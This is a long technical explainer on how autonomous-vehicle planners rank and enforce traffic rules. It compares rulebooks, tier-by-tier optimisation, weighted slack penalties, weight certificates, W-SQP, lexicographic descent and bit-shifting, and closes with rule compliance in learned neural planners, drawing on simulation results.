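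The scene is artificial, because a car that could brake at 10 m/s², the figure Maierhofer and colleagues used for motorways, would have stopped with metres to spare. The score also doesn't account for how many people are in each vehicle, and the planner needs a reliable judgement of fault before the crash. Still, the experiment shows that changing the ranking, with the same scene and planner, can change whom the car hits. It cannot settle whether fault should outrank harm, which is an ethical question.

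Censi and colleagues do not think engineers should settle it either. They want national and global regulation, following informed public debate, to set the rules and priorities that concern safety and liability. In their view, only human safety's place at the top of the order is fixed, and all other priorities between groups of rules are open to discussion. In 2019 nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules, for driving without human supervision in a limited area. They estimate that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in about a dozen ranked groups.

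### Relaxing the rules rank by rank

A rulebook defines which trajectory is best but not how to find it. Minimum-violation planning searches for a trajectory that breaks the rules as little as possible, in order of priority. Early versions often measured a violation by how long it lasted and used very simple models of how a vehicle moves. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a detailed model of steering and acceleration.

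Their method enforces rules with control barrier functions. A control barrier function starts from a margin that is positive while the car obeys a rule, such as the distance to a pedestrian minus the required distance. It then limits how fast the margin may shrink. In the simplest case:

rate of change of margin ≥ −k × margin

If k is 0.5 per second, a car with 4 metres to spare may lose up to 2 metres per second, and a car with 1 metre to spare may lose up to half a metre per second. With no margin left, the car may not get any closer. A car that starts out obeying the rule therefore keeps obeying it, as long as some available command meets the condition. Xiao and colleagues use a more elaborate version because their commands change the car's acceleration and steering rate, which affect distances only after a delay. A second type of function, a control Lyapunov function, draws the car back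 towards the middle of its lane.

Rules conflict when no command meets all the conditions at once. The planner then gives up rules as follows:

1. It puts equally ranked rules into classes and orders the classes from lowest to highest. No two rules may be left unranked.
2. It tries to drive the whole scene with every rule in force.
3. If that fails, it relaxes the lowest class. Each rule in the class gets an allowance for violation, and the planner pays a penalty for the square of the allowance. All other rules stay strict.
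4. If that fails too, it moves to the next combination. With three classes, it tries the lowest, then the middle, then both, and only then any combination that includes the highest.
5. It stops at the first combination that works and checks which allowances the car actually used.

The car's physical limits always apply. Each small optimisation takes less than 0.01 seconds, but the planner must solve one at every time step, and the number of combinations doubles with each added class. The dozen ranked classes that Censi and colleagues had in mind would give up to 4,096 combinations.

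Xiao and colleagues tried the method in three simulated scenes with parked cars, a moving car and pedestrians. The planner could not satisfy all eight rules in any scene, but it only had to relax the minimum speed. In the third scene, the car stopped behind a parked vehicle and stayed there. This was the best possible behaviour under the chosen ranking, but the researchers thought it might be undesirable, so they relaxed the lane-keeping and comfort rules as well, and the car went round.

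The same machinery can judge a trajectory after the fact. The software first computes the trajectory's violation scores. A trajectory that breaks no rule passes. Otherwise, the software searches for a better one, relaxing only classes up to the highest that the candidate broke. The candidate fails if the search succeeds. Xiao and colleagues drew a candidate by hand for each scene, and all three failed:

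| Scene | Violations by the hand-drawn trajectory | Violations by the better one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimum speed 0.682 | Minimum speed 0.539 |
| 2 | Pedestrian clearance 0.01, lane keeping 0.23, clearance from moving vehicles 0.22 | Lane keeping 0.124, minimum speed 0.111 |
| 3 | Lane keeping 0.025, clearance from moving vehicles 0.01 | Lane keeping 0.028, minimum speed 0.742 |

In the third scene, the hand-drawn trajectory failed because it came very slightly too close to a moving vehicle. The better trajectory avoided this by keeping the car far below the minimum speed. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the test is too strict for practical use, because a tiny improvement is enough to fail a candidate, and they suggest adding a "provisional pass" that triggers further review. A pass also shows only that the software found no better trajectory, and a more thorough search might have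 found one.

### Turning the ranking into one number

Trying combinations one after another is slow, and the method of Xiao and colleagues also needs a reference path to follow. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, mostly from the chip-maker NVIDIA, avoided both by giving each trajectory a single reward that reflects its rank. For N rules, with rule 1 the most important, the rank is:

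rank = 2^N − Σ 2^(N−i) · s_i

Here s_i is 1 if the trajectory satisfies rule i and 0 if it doesn't. Rank 1 is the best. With three rules, a trajectory that satisfies only rule 1 has rank 8 − 4 = 4. One that satisfies rules 2 and 3 but breaks rule 1 has rank 8 − 3 = 5, so the planner prefers the first trajectory.

The reward has to put trajectories in the same order:

R = Σ (a^(N−i+1) · s_i + ρ_i / N)

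The number ρ_i is the rule's STL robustness, rescaled to lie between −a/2 and a/2, and a is any number above 2. Veer and colleagues use 2.01. With three rules, satisfying rule 1 adds about 8.12 to the total, rule 2 adds 4.04 and rule 3 adds 2.01, so rule 1 alone adds 2.07 more than the other two together. The second term, the average robustness, can differ by at most 2.01 between two trajectories, so it can never overturn the ranking and only separates trajectories of equal rank.

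The jump from 0 to 1 gives an optimiser no slope to follow, so Veer and colleagues replace it with a steep, smooth curve. Their proof covers the version with the jump, but with the curve, the order holds only approximately for trajectories that barely satisfy or barely break a rule.

The planner first builds a tree of 7,776 rough trajectories by combining hard acceleration or braking with steering left, right or straight ahead, and selects the one with the highest reward. It then adjusts that trajectory in up to ten small steps along the gradient of the reward. As in model predictive control (MPC), the planner repeats both stages after each action. Because the reward has many local peaks, the planner may not find the best trajectory overall.

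In four simulated road scenes, avoiding collisions ranked first, followed by not crossing a solid line, not crossing a dashed line, lining up with the lane, and keeping to the minimum and maximum speeds. A car that was going too fast to stop behind a stationary vehicle crossed the dashed line when the next lane had a gap. When that lane was occupied, the car crossed the solid line onto the shoulder. A slower car stopped instead, because the minimum speed rule ranks below both line rules. In the fourth scene, a double-parked vehicle left enough room for the car to pass within its lane. Average planning times in these scenes and two at an intersection ranged from 0.091 to 0.105 seconds, and the slowest plan took 0.133 seconds.

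This ranking depends on whether a trajectory breaks a rule, and the size of the violation matters only in a tie. This is awkward when a collision is unavoidable. Suppose one trajectory stays in the lane and hits an obstacle hard, while another crosses a solid line and hits it gently. Both break rule 1, so the planner chooses the first because it doesn't cross the line. If the rulebook scored impact speed, the planner would choose the gentler crash.

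The planners by Xiao and colleagues and by Veer and colleagues are early work, each tested in a handful of simulated scenes. Veer and colleagues also assumed that the other vehicles' movements were known in advance. Neither set of results is evidence of how the planners would perform on a public road.

### Newer planners

Later researchers have tackled the computation a strict ranking requires, its sensitivity to tiny differences, and its failure to account for uncertainty. Halder and colleagues illustrate the sensitivity problem with two trajectories scored on two rules, where lower scores are better. The first trajectory scores 3.005 on the higher-priority rule and 100 on the other, while the second scores 3.006 and 2. A lexicographic order ranks the first trajectory higher, although it is only negligibly better on the higher-priority rule and much worse on the other.

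Their remedy is to sort each score into levels. Exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h might count as the same level, and exceeding it by 10 km/h as a much higher one. The software then writes the levels side by side as one binary number, with the most important rule first. In their scene with a broken-down vehicle, collision takes one binary digit, progress three and lane keeping two. A trajectory with no collision, level 1 on progress and level 1 on lane keeping becomes 0 001 01, or 5. One that stays in its lane but makes little progress becomes 0 101 00, or 20. A colliding trajectory scores 48. The planner picks the trajectory with the smallest number, which respects the ranking of the levels exactly. Sorting scores into levels loses detail, though, and levels that are too coarse can reverse the order given by the original scores.

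Halder and colleagues tested 12 ranked STL rules on 1,750 scenes from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenarios. Their planner took 0.38 seconds on average. The standard alternative, which optimises one rule at a time and holds each result fixed while it moves to the next, took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51.3% of the scenes. When both methods found a solution, the quality was nearly the same. In one busy intersection scene, the planner moved the car aside for an ambulance, returned it to its lane, and braked hard when an impatient driver cut in. The tests used only two collision levels, hit or no hit, so this version would not favour a gentler crash, though the method allows more levels. The planner has not yet been tested on real roads.

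Halder and colleagues also restrict when the car may use a minimum-violation planner. A normal planner first looks for a trajectory that obeys every rule, and a repair step may try to fix one that doesn't. Minimum-violation planning begins only if these fail. Halder and colleagues recommend that a human operator or an automated check approve the manoeuvre, because it breaks a rule on purpose. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

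Uncertainty affects the choice even when the ranking stays fixed. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Some of them might step out if the car slows, because they think it is giving way. Collision avoidance ranks first and lane keeping second, with traffic flow and comfort below. The probabilities are illustrative, and the collision score is the square of the impact speed:

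| Manoeuvre | Chance of a collision | Score if it happens | Expected score | Lower rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | Traffic flow |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Move over by 1 metre | 0 | 0 | 0 | Lane keeping |

Wongpiromsarn assigns each rule a risk measure and a threshold, and treats all risks below the threshold as equally acceptable. If a 0.1% chance of a collision is acceptable, the car should keep going, since that breaks no other rule. If it isn't, the car should brake, or move over if the lane-keeping threshold allows a metre of deviation. Slowing gently has the highest, and therefore worst, expected score, but it can still be the best option if the risk measure is the worst case and the threshold is between 175 and 225. The thresholds also reduce oversensitivity, because once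 a trajectory is safe enough under a higher-priority rule, the planner can use lower-priority rules to choose.

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* adds an algorithm for computing the best policy under such a scheme. The algorithm divides the possible policies into regions and discards those that cannot contain the best one. It can stop at any time and give, for each rule, a proven limit on how far its answer might be from the best available. The proof requires a known bound on how quickly each risk changes as the policy changes, which may be hard to establish in real traffic. Wongpiromsarn tested the algorithm on an artificial problem and a simulated motorway merge.

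Some engineers have given up the strict order of rules for faster computation. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues apply a rulebook ten times a second through weighted penalties. They state that these penalties favour higher-priority rules but do not enforce a lexicographic order.

### Do people agree on the order?

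A public rulebook would be easier to write if people agreed on how a car should drive, but the evidence on whether they do is thin and mixed. Wongpiromsarn cites preference data in which people disagreed about the best way to drive. Veer and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Helou and colleagues, *The Reasonable Crowd*, as a sign that ranked rules can model human driving well. Both can be true, since a ranking might predict most people's choices while a sizeable minority prefers something else.

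People can also disagree about trajectories while agreeing about priorities. Two people who both put pedestrians first and lane keeping second could choose differently in Wongpiromsarn's example because one accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision and the other doesn't. If a survey asked only which trajectory people preferred, researchers could mistake different risk tolerances for different values.

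The right order may also vary with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenes with ranked rules, offers its rankings only as reference baselines because different driving contexts call for different priorities. It proposes using data to adjust the rankings. Researchers' rankings already differ on whether the car should go round a blockage. Censi and colleagues rank getting past the obstacle above staying in lane, while Veer and colleagues rank staying within the lane lines above continuing to move. Halder and colleagues use both orders in the same paper. They rank progress above lane keeping in their scene with the broken-down vehicle, but their list of 12 rules puts lane keeping sixth and keeping to the schedule last.

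## Can weighted penalties reproduce a strict order of priority?

Suppose a planner has two trajectories left to choose from. Trajectory A has a violation score of 0.01 on the higher-ranked of two rules and 0 on the lower one. Trajectory B scores 0 and 5. A lexicographic order puts B first, because B does better on the higher rule. If the planner adds up weighted penalties instead, its choice depends on the weights:

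| Weights | Scores of A | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 0.01 and 0 | 1 | 5 | A |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.01 and 0 | 10 | 5 | B |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.001 and 0 | 1 | 5 | A |

The planner chooses B in the first two rows only if the higher rule's weight is more than 500 times the lower rule's. In the third row, A's violation is ten times smaller, so the ratio must exceed 5,000. Whatever weights the engineer picks, the planner will still choose A if A's violation is small enough. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues also point out in *Lexicographic Descent* that the weight needed depends on which two trajectories the planner is comparing, and that in general no finite weight works for every pair.

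The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no formula can combine two continuous scores into a single number that preserves a strict, or lexicographic, order of priority. Each value of the first score would need its own separate range of numbers to hold all the values of the second. Every such range contains a fraction, but a continuous scale has more values than there are fractions, so there cannot be a separate range for every value. Engineers who want a strict order therefore have to give up the single total or restrict the problem.

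### One tier at a time

The standard exact method never forms a total. It sorts the rules into tiers, which are groups of equally ranked rules, and works down them:

1. Among all the trajectories the car could physically drive, find the lowest possible violation of the top tier.
2. Keep only the trajectories that achieve this minimum, and find the lowest violation of the second tier among them.
3. Continue down the tiers, freezing each result before moving on.
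4. Among the trajectories that remain, minimise the performance cost, such as the gap between the car's speed and the speed it is aiming for.

In the example, the first step discards A, no matter how much better A does on the lower rule. With L tiers, the planner solves L + 1 optimisation problems, far fewer than it would need to test every combination of relaxed rules, but it has to solve them each time it replans, often ten times a second.

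In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) at Torc Robotics, a self-driving-truck company, timed research prototypes in the driving simulator nuPlan. With three tiers, the tier-by-tier method took a median of 10.85 seconds per planning step, and one weighted optimisation took 1.14 seconds. Neither prototype had been optimised for speed, and both far exceeded the 0.1 seconds available. Setting up the optimisation problems took about a fifth of the tier-by-tier time, so faster code for that part alone would speed the method up by a factor of at most 1.27.

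Freezing can also leave the planner without a usable trajectory, as it did in about half the scenes that Halder and colleagues tested. Their solver generates trajectories at random, and at each stage it had to discard any that did not match the frozen results. A different solver might have failed less often.

When the method works, the order of priority changes how the planner behaves. Hajieghrary and colleagues compared the tier-by-tier planner with an older one that gave all rules one flat weighting. The tier-by-tier planner did better, in lexicographic terms, in 12 of 16 scenarios, and in most of those 12 it did so by overlapping less with other vehicles. But violations of the comfort rules rose by a median of 596%, since a strict order allows any loss of comfort in return for any gain in safety.

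### Slack variables and the single optimisation

The faster approach puts every rule into one optimisation by means of slack variables. Take a speed limit of 50 km/h. As a hard constraint, the car's speed v must satisfy v − 50 ≤ 0. With a slack variable s, the condition becomes:

v − 50 ≤ s, with s ≥ 0

The planner may now choose a speed of 53 km/h, but only by setting s to at least 3, and it pays a penalty for s. Since a larger slack costs more and gains nothing, s ends up equal to the size of the violation. With several tiers, the planner minimises:

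J + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_L V_L

J is the performance cost, V₁ is the total penalty on the slacks in the top tier, and w₁ is that tier's weight. A solution exists whenever the car can move at all, because enough slack satisfies any rule.

The penalty can grow in proportion to the slack or to its square, and this choice matters more than it may appear to. Suppose the car would prefer to drive at 60 km/h, and its performance cost is (60 − v)². The planner then settles on these speeds:

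| Weight | Speed with a linear penalty | Speed with a squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 55.5 km/h | 51 km/h |
| 20 | 50 km/h | 50.48 km/h |
| 99 | 50 km/h | 50.1 km/h |
| 999 | 50 km/h | 50.01 km/h |

With a linear penalty, every extra km/h above the limit adds the same penalty. Once that amount is at least what the car gains from the extra speed, which happens here at a weight of 20, the car obeys the limit exactly. A squared penalty is almost flat near zero, so the first fraction of a km/h above the limit adds almost no penalty, and raising the weight shrinks the violation but never removes it.

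Hajieghrary and colleagues prove this more generally. If a rule forbids something the car would otherwise do, no finite weight w on a squared penalty makes the car obey the rule exactly, and the remaining violation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/w. The practical difference may be small. When they switched their planner from linear to squared penalties, comfort violations rose, but they could not distinguish any change in safety violations from chance.

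### When is a fixed weight exact?

The opening example assumed that the gain on the lower rule stayed at 5 however small the violation of the higher rule. In some problems, though, a tiny violation allows only a tiny gain. A fixed weight on the higher rule then gives the same answer as the strict order, provided the weight is larger than the highest possible ratio of gain to violation.

Weighted penalties can reproduce a strict order of priority in convex problems. In a convex problem, any blend of two possible trajectories is also possible, and it scores no worse than the same blend of their scores. Each trajectory can be plotted as a point, with one axis for each tier's violation and one for the performance cost. The weights set the tilt of a flat surface, and minimising the weighted total amounts to sliding that surface until it first touches the set of points. The weights reproduce the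 strict order if the surface touches the set at the solution found by optimising one tier at a time, in order of priority. If the rules, the performance cost and the penalties are all linear, that solution is a sharp corner of the set, where surfaces with many different tilts can touch it, so many different weights can work.

A small example from Hajieghrary and colleagues has two quantities, x and y, each between 0 and 10. The higher-ranked rule is x + y ≤ 8, the lower is x ≤ 3, and the performance cost is −2x − y, so larger values are better. Working tier by tier gives x = 3 and y = 5. A single optimisation with linear penalties gives the same answer whenever both weights are above 1. Weights of 2 and 50, which give the lower-ranked rule the larger weight, work as well as 50 and 2. With weights of 2 and 0.5, the planner breaks the lower rule by setting x to 8 and y to 0, because each unit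 it moves from y to x improves performance by 1 and adds a penalty of only 0.5. The two rules don't conflict here, so each weight only has to be large enough to stop the planner breaking the rule to improve performance. Where rules do conflict, the higher one's weight must also be large enough relative to the lower one's.

This leads to a procedure for calculating weights, instead of the usual practice of spacing them far apart. The software first solves a recorded scene tier by tier and identifies which rules the solution breaks and which it only just obeys. It then converts the conditions for a matching weighted solution into a set of linear inequalities. Any weights that satisfy the inequalities are exact for that scene. The software picks the point deepest inside the region they define, and the distance to the nearest boundary shows how far the weights could change before they stopped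 being exact. Hajieghrary and colleagues call the result a weight certificate. On 1,000 randomly generated problems, the certificate's predictions matched direct solutions at every conclusive test point.

They then computed certificates for 14 classes of driving scenario and obtained a usable one in 11. The weights for safety, legal and comfort rules were surprisingly close together:

| Ratio of the three weights | Number of classes |
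|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 3 |
| About 2 : 1 : 1 | 6 |
| 168 : 1 : 1 | 1 |
| 1,503 : 1 : 1 | 1 |

The engineers ranked the planner's tiers correctly and set their weights by hand in a ratio of 100:10:1. In a separate check of 16 classes, these weights reproduced the strict order of priority exactly in only one. In two others, the comfort weight was 10 but needed to be at least 89 to stop the planner from giving up comfort for speed.

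In the three classes with identical weights, each weight was 50 million, the middle of the range the software was allowed to search. The permitted region filled most of that range, so almost any large weights would have worked. The equal weights mainly reflect the decision to pick the middle, so near-equal weights do not mean that the tiers matter equally. Still, the result shows that weights can reproduce a strict order without being far apart.

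### How long a certificate lasts

A certificate applies to one planning problem, and the car solves a new one every tenth of a second. When Hajieghrary and colleagues sampled each recorded drive every 2.5 seconds, they found no drive where one set of weights was exact at every sampled moment. On one drive behind a slow vehicle, which they recorded at every planning step, they could certify weights at 83 of the 144 usable steps. The median certificate no longer held at the next step, and the longest lasted 0.3 seconds.

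A certificate stops being valid when the set of rules limiting the car changes. On the drive behind the slow vehicle, that set changed from one step to the next in 140 of 143 cases. In the two classes where the set stayed the same, the certified weights remained exact at every sampled moment.

One remedy is to watch for expired certificates and switch to the tier-by-tier method when one is detected. Testing the weights properly would mean solving the tiers anyway, so Hajieghrary and colleagues used a check that needed less computation: whether the car was obeying the same tiers as when the software computed the weights. This check caught 55% of expired certificates and wrongly flagged 17% of valid ones. It caught all 16 expiries in changes to the left lane and none of the 16 behind a slow vehicle. The planner switched methods on 35% of steps, well above the 20% limit the team had set in advance,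 and took a median of 6.10 seconds per step.

The calibrated weights still helped somewhat after they had expired. Of the episodes in which the planner broke a legal rule, 46% matched an episode in the tier-by-tier planner's record, up from 23% with the hand-set weights. The match rate measures resemblance to the strict order, not safety. In a direct comparison of rule violations, the calibrated weights did better in five scenarios, worse in four and the same in two, which is no clear improvement.

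The planner that switched between methods did better than the tier-by-tier planner in nine of eleven scenarios. The team treats this result as worth investigating further, because it was one of three such comparisons and the evidence is not strong enough after accounting for all three. The result is still plausible, since a planner that makes the strictly best choice at each moment can steer itself into a worse position a few seconds later.

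The more basic limit is that the driving problem is not convex. Passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right may both be acceptable, but the average of the two paths goes straight through it. A car's movement also depends on its heading in a non-convex way. The planner therefore replaces the true problem with a convex approximation close to its current plan. A certificate guarantees the strict order only within that approximation, so it does not cover a very different manoeuvre outside it.

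### W-SQP

A month before the certificate paper, largely the same team published W-SQP, a planner that gives up exactness in order to run in real time. Hajieghrary and colleagues sorted nine families of rules into four tiers and gave each tier a squared penalty:

| Tier | Rule families | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collision avoidance, road boundary | 100,000,000 |
| Regulatory | Speed limit, traffic lights, keeping to the route | 100,000 |
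| Comfort | Hard braking, jerk (sudden changes in acceleration), sideways acceleration | 100 |
| Efficiency | Following distance | 1 |

Following distance is in the lowest tier, although many countries require it by law. The top tier contains only a 3-metre buffer around other road users.

Collision avoidance is a soft constraint. Only the car's physical limits on acceleration, steering and speed are hard, so the planner can always return a trajectory, but in principle it can trade some collision clearance for another goal. At these weights it would give up very little, because exceeding the speed limit by 1 m/s for one step adds a penalty of 100,000, the same as intruding about 5 millimetres into the 3-metre buffer in the top tier. Larger failures are more likely to arise because the planner tracks only three other road users, assumes that each will keep a constant velocity, and treats vehicles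 as discs, which leaves the ends of long vehicles uncovered.

All the rules in a tier share one slack variable at each time step. This reduces the number of slacks to 120, from the 483 needed if every rule constraint had its own, and helps the planner run fast enough. But because the collision rule uses squared distance and the road-boundary rule uses plain distance, the same slack relaxes them by different amounts. A slack of 1 that lets the car come 17 centimetres inside the 3-metre buffer also lets it go a metre past its road-edge limit, with no added penalty.

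The team tested W-SQP on 150 scenarios from Waymo's public driving data, chosen for their complexity, in a simulator where other vehicles reacted to the car. It replanned ten times a second. The solve times for a single plan, on one workstation processor, were:

| | Median | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 28.4 ms | 5.74 s |
| 90 ms limit | 28.5 ms | 104 ms |

With the time limit, 11.9% of optimisations ended early and returned the best plan found so far. Some of these unfinished plans were physically impossible, with the car's next position off by as much as 15.5 metres. The software takes only the steering and acceleration commands from such a plan and recalculates where they would take the car. The solver can overrun the limit slightly, so the team does not claim to guarantee the deadline.

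Compliance was close to a human driver's. Across 16 safety and regulatory rules, W-SQP averaged 93.6%, against 93.7% for a replay of the recorded human drive. Two simpler planners scored 91.8% and 91.5%. The average hides several rules on which W-SQP did significantly worse than the human:

| Rule | Human | W-SQP |
|---|---|---|
| Stay off non-traversable surfaces | 99.98% | 97.12% |
| Keep to the speed limit | 99.50% | 97.25% |
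| Stay on the drivable surface | 100.00% | 97.94% |
| Keep out of bike lanes | 99.04% | 98.08% |

Two of these four concern leaving the road, which the planner's top tier is supposed to prevent. W-SQP made up the difference on other rules, mainly by keeping a better following distance. It also did worse on jerk and harsh braking, which the team counted separately. It fell about 10 percentage points behind on two further rules, which measure how closely a car follows the human's recorded path. The team argues that those rules reward imitation rather than good driving, since a replay of the human drive scores 100% by definition.

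These percentages are better for comparing planners than for judging safety. Each is the share of all time steps without a violation, so a rule that rarely applies scores high almost automatically. W-SQP also has no specific term for 12 of the evaluator's 25 rules, including those on stop signs and giving way at crosswalks.

Separating the weights seemed to help. When the team set all four weights to about 10,000, average compliance on the 16 rules fell from 0.04 points below the human's to 0.91 points below. Setting them all to 100 million lowered it slightly further, to 1.03 points below, so the gain came from the ordering rather than from heavier penalties. This result is compatible with the near-equal weights in the certificate paper, which applied to linear penalties in convex problems, one moment at a time.

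### Changing the weights during the search

Penlington and colleagues accept that no fixed weight is enough and let the weights change while the solver runs. Their method, lexicographic descent, starts by giving all the rules similar influence. After each step of the search, it reduces the weight of every rule below the top one, with the lowest-ranked rules' weights shrinking fastest. For any two trajectories, such as A and B, the ratio of the weights eventually passes the threshold at which the weighted total agrees with the strict order.

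The gradual change also addresses a weakness of the tier-by-tier method. Most solvers improve a trajectory in small steps and stop when no small change helps. If the solver considers only the top rule at first, it may stop at a trajectory that is bad for the lower rules, and freezing the result makes that permanent. Including the lower rules from the start can guide the search towards better trajectories.

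The speed of the change matters a great deal. On a simple two-rule problem, with 10,000 starting points per schedule, the slowest of three schedules reached the lexicographic optimum every time, the middle one 73.5% of the time, and the fastest only 2.5%. The method is proven to settle at points where no small change improves the top rule. The tier-by-tier method guarantees no more than this with this kind of solver. The proof does not establish that the point is the best one overall, or that the lower rules end up in the right order.

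On 150 ordinary scenarios from Waymo's data, lexicographic descent and the tier-by-tier planner tied in 117. In two of the others, the tier-by-tier planner got stuck while optimising its lane rule, left the road and stopped. The researchers then built a scene in which a vehicle cuts in and brakes to join a traffic jam while the lane to the left is free. Reaching the destination ranked above staying in lane, so the car should change lanes. Lexicographic descent changed lanes in 14 of 15 variants and produced the preferable result in 13. In one of the two failures it briefly exceeded the speed limit, and in the other it ended up on the shoulder. The tier-by-tier planner stayed behind the jam in all 15.

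Averaged over the 15 variants, though, lexicographic descent had higher violations of the top three rules, including collision clearance. The strict order also holds only in the limit, and the planner was allowed 480 steps for each plan. After those steps, each rule weighed only about 2.2 times as much as the next one down, so the planner could still trade them off against each other.

### Rounding the scores

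Small violations defeat fixed weights only if they can be arbitrarily small. Halder and colleagues remove that possibility by sorting each score into a limited number of levels before adding anything up. Their trick of writing the levels side by side as one binary number, called bit-shifting, is a weighted sum in disguise. In their scene with a broken-down vehicle, the total is:

32 × collision level + 4 × progress level + 1 × lane level

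The lane level is at most 3, so it can never outweigh one level of progress, which counts for 4. Progress and lane keeping together add at most 6 × 4 + 3 = 27, so they can never outweigh a collision, which counts for 32. Because the scores are in levels, the engineer can calculate how large each weight must be for the weighted sum to reproduce the strict order of the levels exactly, even if the problem is not convex. With only two levels per rule, obeyed and broken, the formula gives the same ranking as the pass-or-fail method of Veer and colleagues.

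Only a score of exactly zero falls in the lowest level, so trajectory A in the opening example loses to B however small its violation of the higher rule. Mistakes arise when both trajectories break the higher rule. Suppose one level of the progress rule runs from 5 to 7. A trajectory that scores 5.2 on progress and reaches level 3 on lane keeping should beat one that scores 6.8 and reaches level 2. After rounding, the two tie on progress, so the second wins on lane keeping.

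Finer levels make such reversals rarer. Halder and colleagues tested this on 10,000 random versions of a simple problem with eight ranked rules, for which they could calculate the true optimum. The extra violation caused by rounding fell as they added levels. Once there were about five levels per rule, dividing the levels evenly among the rules worked better than giving more to the higher-ranked or lower-ranked rules.

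The total jumps from one whole number to the next, so a solver can't use its slope to find the minimum. Halder and colleagues use random sampling instead. The solver starts with a sequence of steering and acceleration commands, tries up to 1,000 random variations, and moves the sequence towards the ones with the lowest totals. It repeats this 20 times with smaller and smaller variations, then returns the best trajectory it has found. On the simple problems, its totals averaged 0.26% above the true minimum. The sum ranks the levels exactly, but the search may still miss the best trajectory.

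### Exactness, speed and auditability

| Method | Does it keep the strict order? | Time per plan | What an engineer can inspect afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier by tier | Yes, if every stage finds its true optimum | 10.85 s and 4.9 s in two prototypes | The lowest violation found for each tier |
| Certified linear weights | Yes, in a convex problem, until the certificate expires | 1.14 s | The certificate and its margin |
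| W-SQP | No, it only favours higher tiers | 0.028 s (median) | The violation of each of the planner's rules at every step |
| Lexicographic descent | Only in the limit | Not reported; 480 solver steps | The scores and the schedule of weights |
| Bit-shifting | Yes, for the rounded scores | 0.38 s | The level reached on every rule |

The times come from different computers, rules and scenes, so only large differences are meaningful. The two times for the tier-by-tier method also come from different solvers. Of the five methods, only W-SQP has been shown to replan ten times a second, and it has the weakest guarantee. All the results come from simulation.

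After an incident, an investigator would want to know which rule the car broke, by how much, and whether it had to break it. The methods by Hajieghrary and colleagues and by Halder and colleagues work well for the first two questions. W-SQP logs each rule's violation as a share of that rule's own threshold, because the shared slack reflects only the worst violation in a tier. An investigator can split the bit-shifted total back into a level for each rule.

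It is harder to tell from a log whether the car had to break the rule. In the W-SQP tests, the planner relaxed the route rule on about 17% of steps, the road boundary on 4.9%, collision clearance on 2.5% and the speed limit on 1.6%. The team describes this pattern as intended, but the planner relaxed both safety rules more often than the speed limit, which ranks below them. It may have had no better option on those steps, or it may have traded safety for something less important, and the percentages don't show which. Engineers could find out by replaying the recorded scene offline, where a ten-second planning time does no harm, and using the tier-by-tier method to check whether a trajectory with a smaller safety violation existed.

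## How are rules imposed on a planner that learned to drive from data?

A planner such as W-SQP minimises a formula that engineers wrote, so they can find and change the term for each traffic rule. A neural planner is instead a network with millions of numerical weights that turns a description of the scene, or raw sensor data, into a trajectory or steering and throttle commands. Training adjusts the weights until the output resembles recorded driving. A network that stops at red lights does so because the cars in the recordings usually stopped, and engineers can't identify the weights that encode the rule or edit them to add an exception.

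Researchers have added rules outside the planner's neural network or during its training. Outside the network, software can reject or repair unlawful plans, or a safety filter can override the network's commands. During training, the network can be rewarded for obeying the rules.

### What imitation teaches

A planner that imitates human drivers also imitates their traffic violations. Most of the vehicles that Maierhofer and colleagues checked on German motorways broke at least one rule.

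The same thing happens when the demonstrator is software. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples from an automated driver in the CARLA simulator. Given an image and text, the model produces driving commands and a written explanation. It chose a suitable speed for every test image with clear weather or a wet road, but for only 43.6% of those with ice. The researchers attribute this to the demonstrations, which did not always follow the rules.

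Recordings also contain few examples of uncommon rules. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tested planners on 34 traffic signs in 5,800 simulated scenes. A planner passes a scene only if it obeys the sign and reaches its destination. Eight standard planners scored between 2.9% and 9.0%; the three learned ones scored 2.9%, 3.2% and 5.9%. The planner with the lowest score reached its destination more often than the other seven, so the usual measures of driving success would not have revealed the problem.

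These scores do not show how often such planners would disobey signs in ordinary traffic. None of the eight planners had explicit access to the rules, and the scenes encouraged violations, for example by making the prohibited route shorter.

### Rejecting proposed trajectories

The simplest method is to have the planner propose many trajectories and discard those that break a rule. Software can also rule out whole manoeuvres before any trajectory is generated. Manas and colleagues describe a planner that looks up the rules for the current scene and removes unlawful manoeuvres from its options. In a no-passing zone, for example, it removes lane changes for overtaking.

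Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024) compared their own method with a planner of this kind in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*. The planner generates a set of smooth curves, sorts them by cost, and checks each in turn for drivability, collisions and rule violations, stopping at the first that passes. The same checks would work on a neural network's proposals, though these curves did not come from one.

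An accepted trajectory is guaranteed to satisfy the encoded rules if perception is correct and other road users move as predicted, but it's possible that no candidate will pass. In one scene, a car close to an intersection had to give way, and none of the first 270 candidates was acceptable. The planner found an acceptable one only after the researchers increased the number of candidates to 5,508, and the search took 1.8 seconds. When a search fails, the software can't determine whether a lawful trajectory exists.

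The car then needs a fallback, such as an emergency stop. Alternatively, the planner can score the candidates with a rulebook and take the least bad one. This produces a trajectory whenever there is at least one candidate, but that trajectory may break a rule.
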